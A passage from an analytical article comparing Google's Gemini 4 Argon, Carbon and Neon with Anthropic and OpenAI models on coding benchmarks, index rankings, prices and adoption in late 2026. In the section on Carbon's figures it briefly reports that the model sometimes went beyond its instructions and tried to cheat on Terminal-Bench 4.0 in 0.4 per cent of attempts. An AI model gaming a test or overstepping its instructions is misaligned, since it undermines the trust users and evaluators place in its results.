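| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 77.9% | 57% | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 from December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | – | 64% | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 from December |
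| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | – | – | $3 / $15 | $3 / $15 |

Prices are per million tokens. The DeepSWE scores and the Terminal-Bench score for 3.8 Flash are Google's own, while Artificial Analysis measured Argon and Carbon on Terminal-Bench.

Datacurve has since run DeepSWE on 3.8 Flash itself and got 73.8 per cent, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a table of results from many sources. That confirms the score Google advertised at launch. Argon scored only about 4 points higher, and such a difference typically varies by about 3 points by chance, so Argon may be little better at this kind of task. Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.3 per cent in Anthropic's own test, about the same as 3.8 Flash, Google's cheap model from September. The table's highest score is the 79 per cent Meta reported for its model Muse Wonder. DeepSWE no longer separates the leading models well,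 so a tie on it meant less in November than in September.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has long and varied tasks, separates the models better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon scored 57 per cent, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher, led by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64 per cent. Argon was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months, so a larger model may account for much of the gain.

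### Carbon's first place

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Argon came next with 50 points, 8 behind Claude Opus 5.5. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon first with 59, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google had last led in April, in a three-way tie, according to Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026).

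Carbon's position on the index came from tests outside coding. Coding counts for a quarter of the new version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Carbon had the best score on four of the nine tests, and those four cover academic questions, scientific research, factual knowledge and automated office work. On the Coding Agent Index, Carbon in Antigravity scored 59, behind Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at 62.

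Carbon also came second on FrontierCode 1.1, the test of production code quality, with 51 per cent against 56 per cent for Opus 5.5. Google had reported 43.6 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August. Carbon's score and Google's figure come from different testers, but they suggest that Gemini's code quality improved much less than its ability to finish long jobs.

Google's own comparison was more flattering. In *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, Franzen (2026) reported for VentureBeat that Carbon had the best result in 15 of the comparison's 17 rows, while OpenAI led on one software engineering test and Anthropic on one computer-use test. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model and emphasised cybersecurity and long tasks. Press coverage emphasised coding as well as cybersecurity, as in Dent (2026), *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon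 promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*.

Some of Google's more specific figures, which 杨 (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* for the Chinese site DoNews, address complaints that programmers had made about Flash. Carbon went beyond its instructions 26 per cent less often than before, and did less than the user asked 29 per cent less often. It tried to cheat in 0.4 per cent of attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0 and never succeeded. On CWE-Bench, which tests how well models fix security flaws, it scored 71 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for 3.8 Flash Cyber in September. These results need independent confirmation, but the CWE-Bench score is a large gain on a practical coding task.

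But Carbon was slow. Developers told Huxiu's writer that it generated text two to four times more slowly. Artificial Analysis measured about 57 tokens a second, compared with about 300 for 3.8 Flash. An average task on the new index took Carbon 36 minutes. That wait is acceptable for a job left to run overnight, but a programmer who wants to check each change would spend much of the day waiting.

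### The order in November

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it took first place on the Intelligence Index. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November. Carbon had led the index for about 12 days, during which only selected security teams could use it.

OpenAI followed a week later. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and passed Carbon.

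| Date | First on the Intelligence Index | Google's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points | Argon, 50 points |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 points | Carbon, 59 points |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Carbon, 60 points |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Neon, 61 points |

Artificial Analysis raised the scores of Carbon and Opus 5.5 by one point each between October and November, which left their order unchanged. Neon took third place, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google was still third at the start of December.

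The gap in coding was smaller. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted the model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost, and independent results support this. On the Coding Agent Index, Neon in Antigravity scored 59, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code each scored 58. An average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Fable 5.2.

Neon's 59 is a better result than Carbon's 59 in October, because scores on the test have dropped since then. By November, Artificial Analysis listed Carbon at 55 and Opus 5.5 at 58, both 4 points lower than three weeks earlier. The firm probably changed the test, since two companies' models are unlikely to have got worse by the same amount. The comparison published with Neon names only Claude models as competitors, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex did better.

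Neon also made Carbon hard to justify for most coding. At high effort, Neon matched Carbon's score on the Intelligence Index for less than half the cost per task, based on Carbon's standard price. That price applied after Carbon's launch discount ended on 30 November.

### How many weeks behind?

The gap, measured in time, depends on the test and on what counts as a release. For example, Artificial Analysis published GPT-6 Astra's scores on 3 September, and Argon matched its 53 points on 30 September. Google had therefore apparently caught up in 27 days, or in 40 if we count until the public could use Argon.

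Four weeks later, Astra led Argon by 7 points, 57 to 50, on the new version of the index. Google first passed Astra on that version with Carbon, 55 days after Astra's scores appeared, or 68 days counting to Carbon's public release. Google was therefore four to ten weeks behind a single OpenAI model.

Coding results give a narrower range for Google's delay. GPT-5.6 reached 72.7 per cent on DeepSWE on 9 July, according to LLM Reference, and 3.8 Flash matched it on 2 September, 55 days later. Artificial Analysis was already comparing other models with Opus 5.5 on 30 September. With Neon, Google matched it as a coding agent on 18 November, at least 49 days later. The delay had hardly changed, though the second test was more demanding because it covered the whole product.

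On this test, Google's Neon reached a level that Anthropic had offered since September with Opus 5.5. Neon matched Fable 5.2 only nine days after its launch, but Fable 5.2 scored no higher than Opus 5.5.

Being seven weeks late also matters less because Anthropic's top score had not risen in the meantime. Its two best models tied at 58 on the Coding Agent Index, so once Neon reached that score, Google had no stronger Claude model left to catch. A new Anthropic release could reopen the gap at any time.

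### What programmers and companies chose

There are no good public figures for how many programmers used Gemini for coding that autumn. In May, Pichai made a claim about Antigravity's growth without saying how many users it had, and Google's July figure for API traffic didn't separate coding from other uses. Antigravity has no public figure comparable to the weekly users reported for Codex.

Alphabet's third-quarter results don't show whether Google closed the coding gap. Huxiu reported strong growth in the cloud business, but Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so some of that growth may have come from programmers using Claude Code. Google had announced Carbon about three hours before the results call, but the model's first place did little to reassure investors. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10 per cent at one point that evening, after weak advertising revenue and a second quarter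 of negative free cash flow.

In late October GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, released Copilot Fusion, which divides coding work among models from Anthropic and OpenAI rather than Google. Artificial Analysis scored it 2 points below Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and about level with Carbon. It cost half as much as Opus. GitHub's choice is weak evidence that companies thought little of Gemini, because Microsoft owns GitHub, competes with Google and is a major investor in OpenAI. GitHub also couldn't have built a public product on Carbon while Google was still restricting access to it.

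User votes are a little more informative. On WebDev Arena, people compare web applications built by different models and vote for the better one. 杨 reported that Carbon ranked fourth there at launch with 1,769 points, 89 more than its predecessor. Under the usual Elo formula, an 89-point lead means winning about five out of eight comparisons against the older model. Voters judge only finished web pages, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well Carbon repairs a large codebase.

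Google again offered its own engineers' opinion. Varun Mohan, the head of Antigravity, wrote that people had "really enjoyed using" Carbon internally for their hardest tasks, as Franzen reported. This is better evidence than the anonymous claim about 3.8 Flash and Opus because Mohan is named, but he runs the product in question and did not compare Carbon with a rival's model.

Some programmers could not easily try Carbon. Google at first limited it to Ultra subscribers in Antigravity and the Gemini app, and that plan starts at $99.99 a month in the United States. Others could pay by the token through the API. Neon was also available on the cheaper Pro plan, so it had a better chance of attracting users.

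Traffic on services that route requests to many companies' models would be useful evidence, but it leaves out people who subscribe directly to Claude Code, Codex or Antigravity. Routing services also often rank models by tokens, which favours models that use more per task. Neon uses about 15 per cent more output tokens per task than Carbon, so it would look more popular even if programmers gave both the same amount of work. A survey could avoid this by asking programmers which agent they use for most of their work, rather than whether they use Gemini, which would count everyone who had tried it once.

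### Recovery or moving target

Google's recovery probably began before 3.8 Flash, the model that the press noticed, because the larger gain on DeepSWE had come with 3.7 Flash in August. 3.8 Flash then tied with the best models on DeepSWE, and Datacurve confirmed the score in its own test. A stronger Gemini model followed within a month.

On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, only 2 points more than 3.8 Flash. By 30 September their scores were 53 and 41, evidently because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. 3.8 Flash had been further behind than its first score suggested. The harder index gave little sign that Google would catch up, but Argon later removed the 12-point difference. Google had also begun pre-training Gemini 4 by July. The Flash models may have helped by letting Google try out training methods, but the larger models did most to close the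 gap on long tasks.

Rivals also improved, but the coding scores suggest that Google improved faster. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days with GPT-6.1 Sol, which gained 3 points on the Coding Agent Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). During September, the best reported result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from about 56 to 64 per cent, while Google's best rose from 19 to 57. Google's gain was about 30 points larger, and differences between testers could explain only a few of those points.

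The claim fits prices much better. In early September, 3.8 Flash was the cheapest model at its level of intelligence. On 29 September, 27 days after 3.8 Flash's release, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher on the Intelligence Index at $0.72 per task. Artificial Analysis found no cheaper model at any level GPT-6.1 Sol could reach. It reported that by 17 November only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the cost frontier, so Google no longer had any there. Franzen listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, less than a seventh of 3.8 Flash's discounted price.

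Google therefore came close to the leaders by using larger, more expensive models, but lost the price advantage that had made 3.8 Flash stand out. Neon's token prices are four times the introductory prices of 3.8 Flash. Huxiu reported that Google was working on a distilled version of Carbon, a smaller model trained to imitate it, and hoped to offer this version to a billion users. If the smaller model keeps most of Carbon's coding ability, Google could compete on price again.
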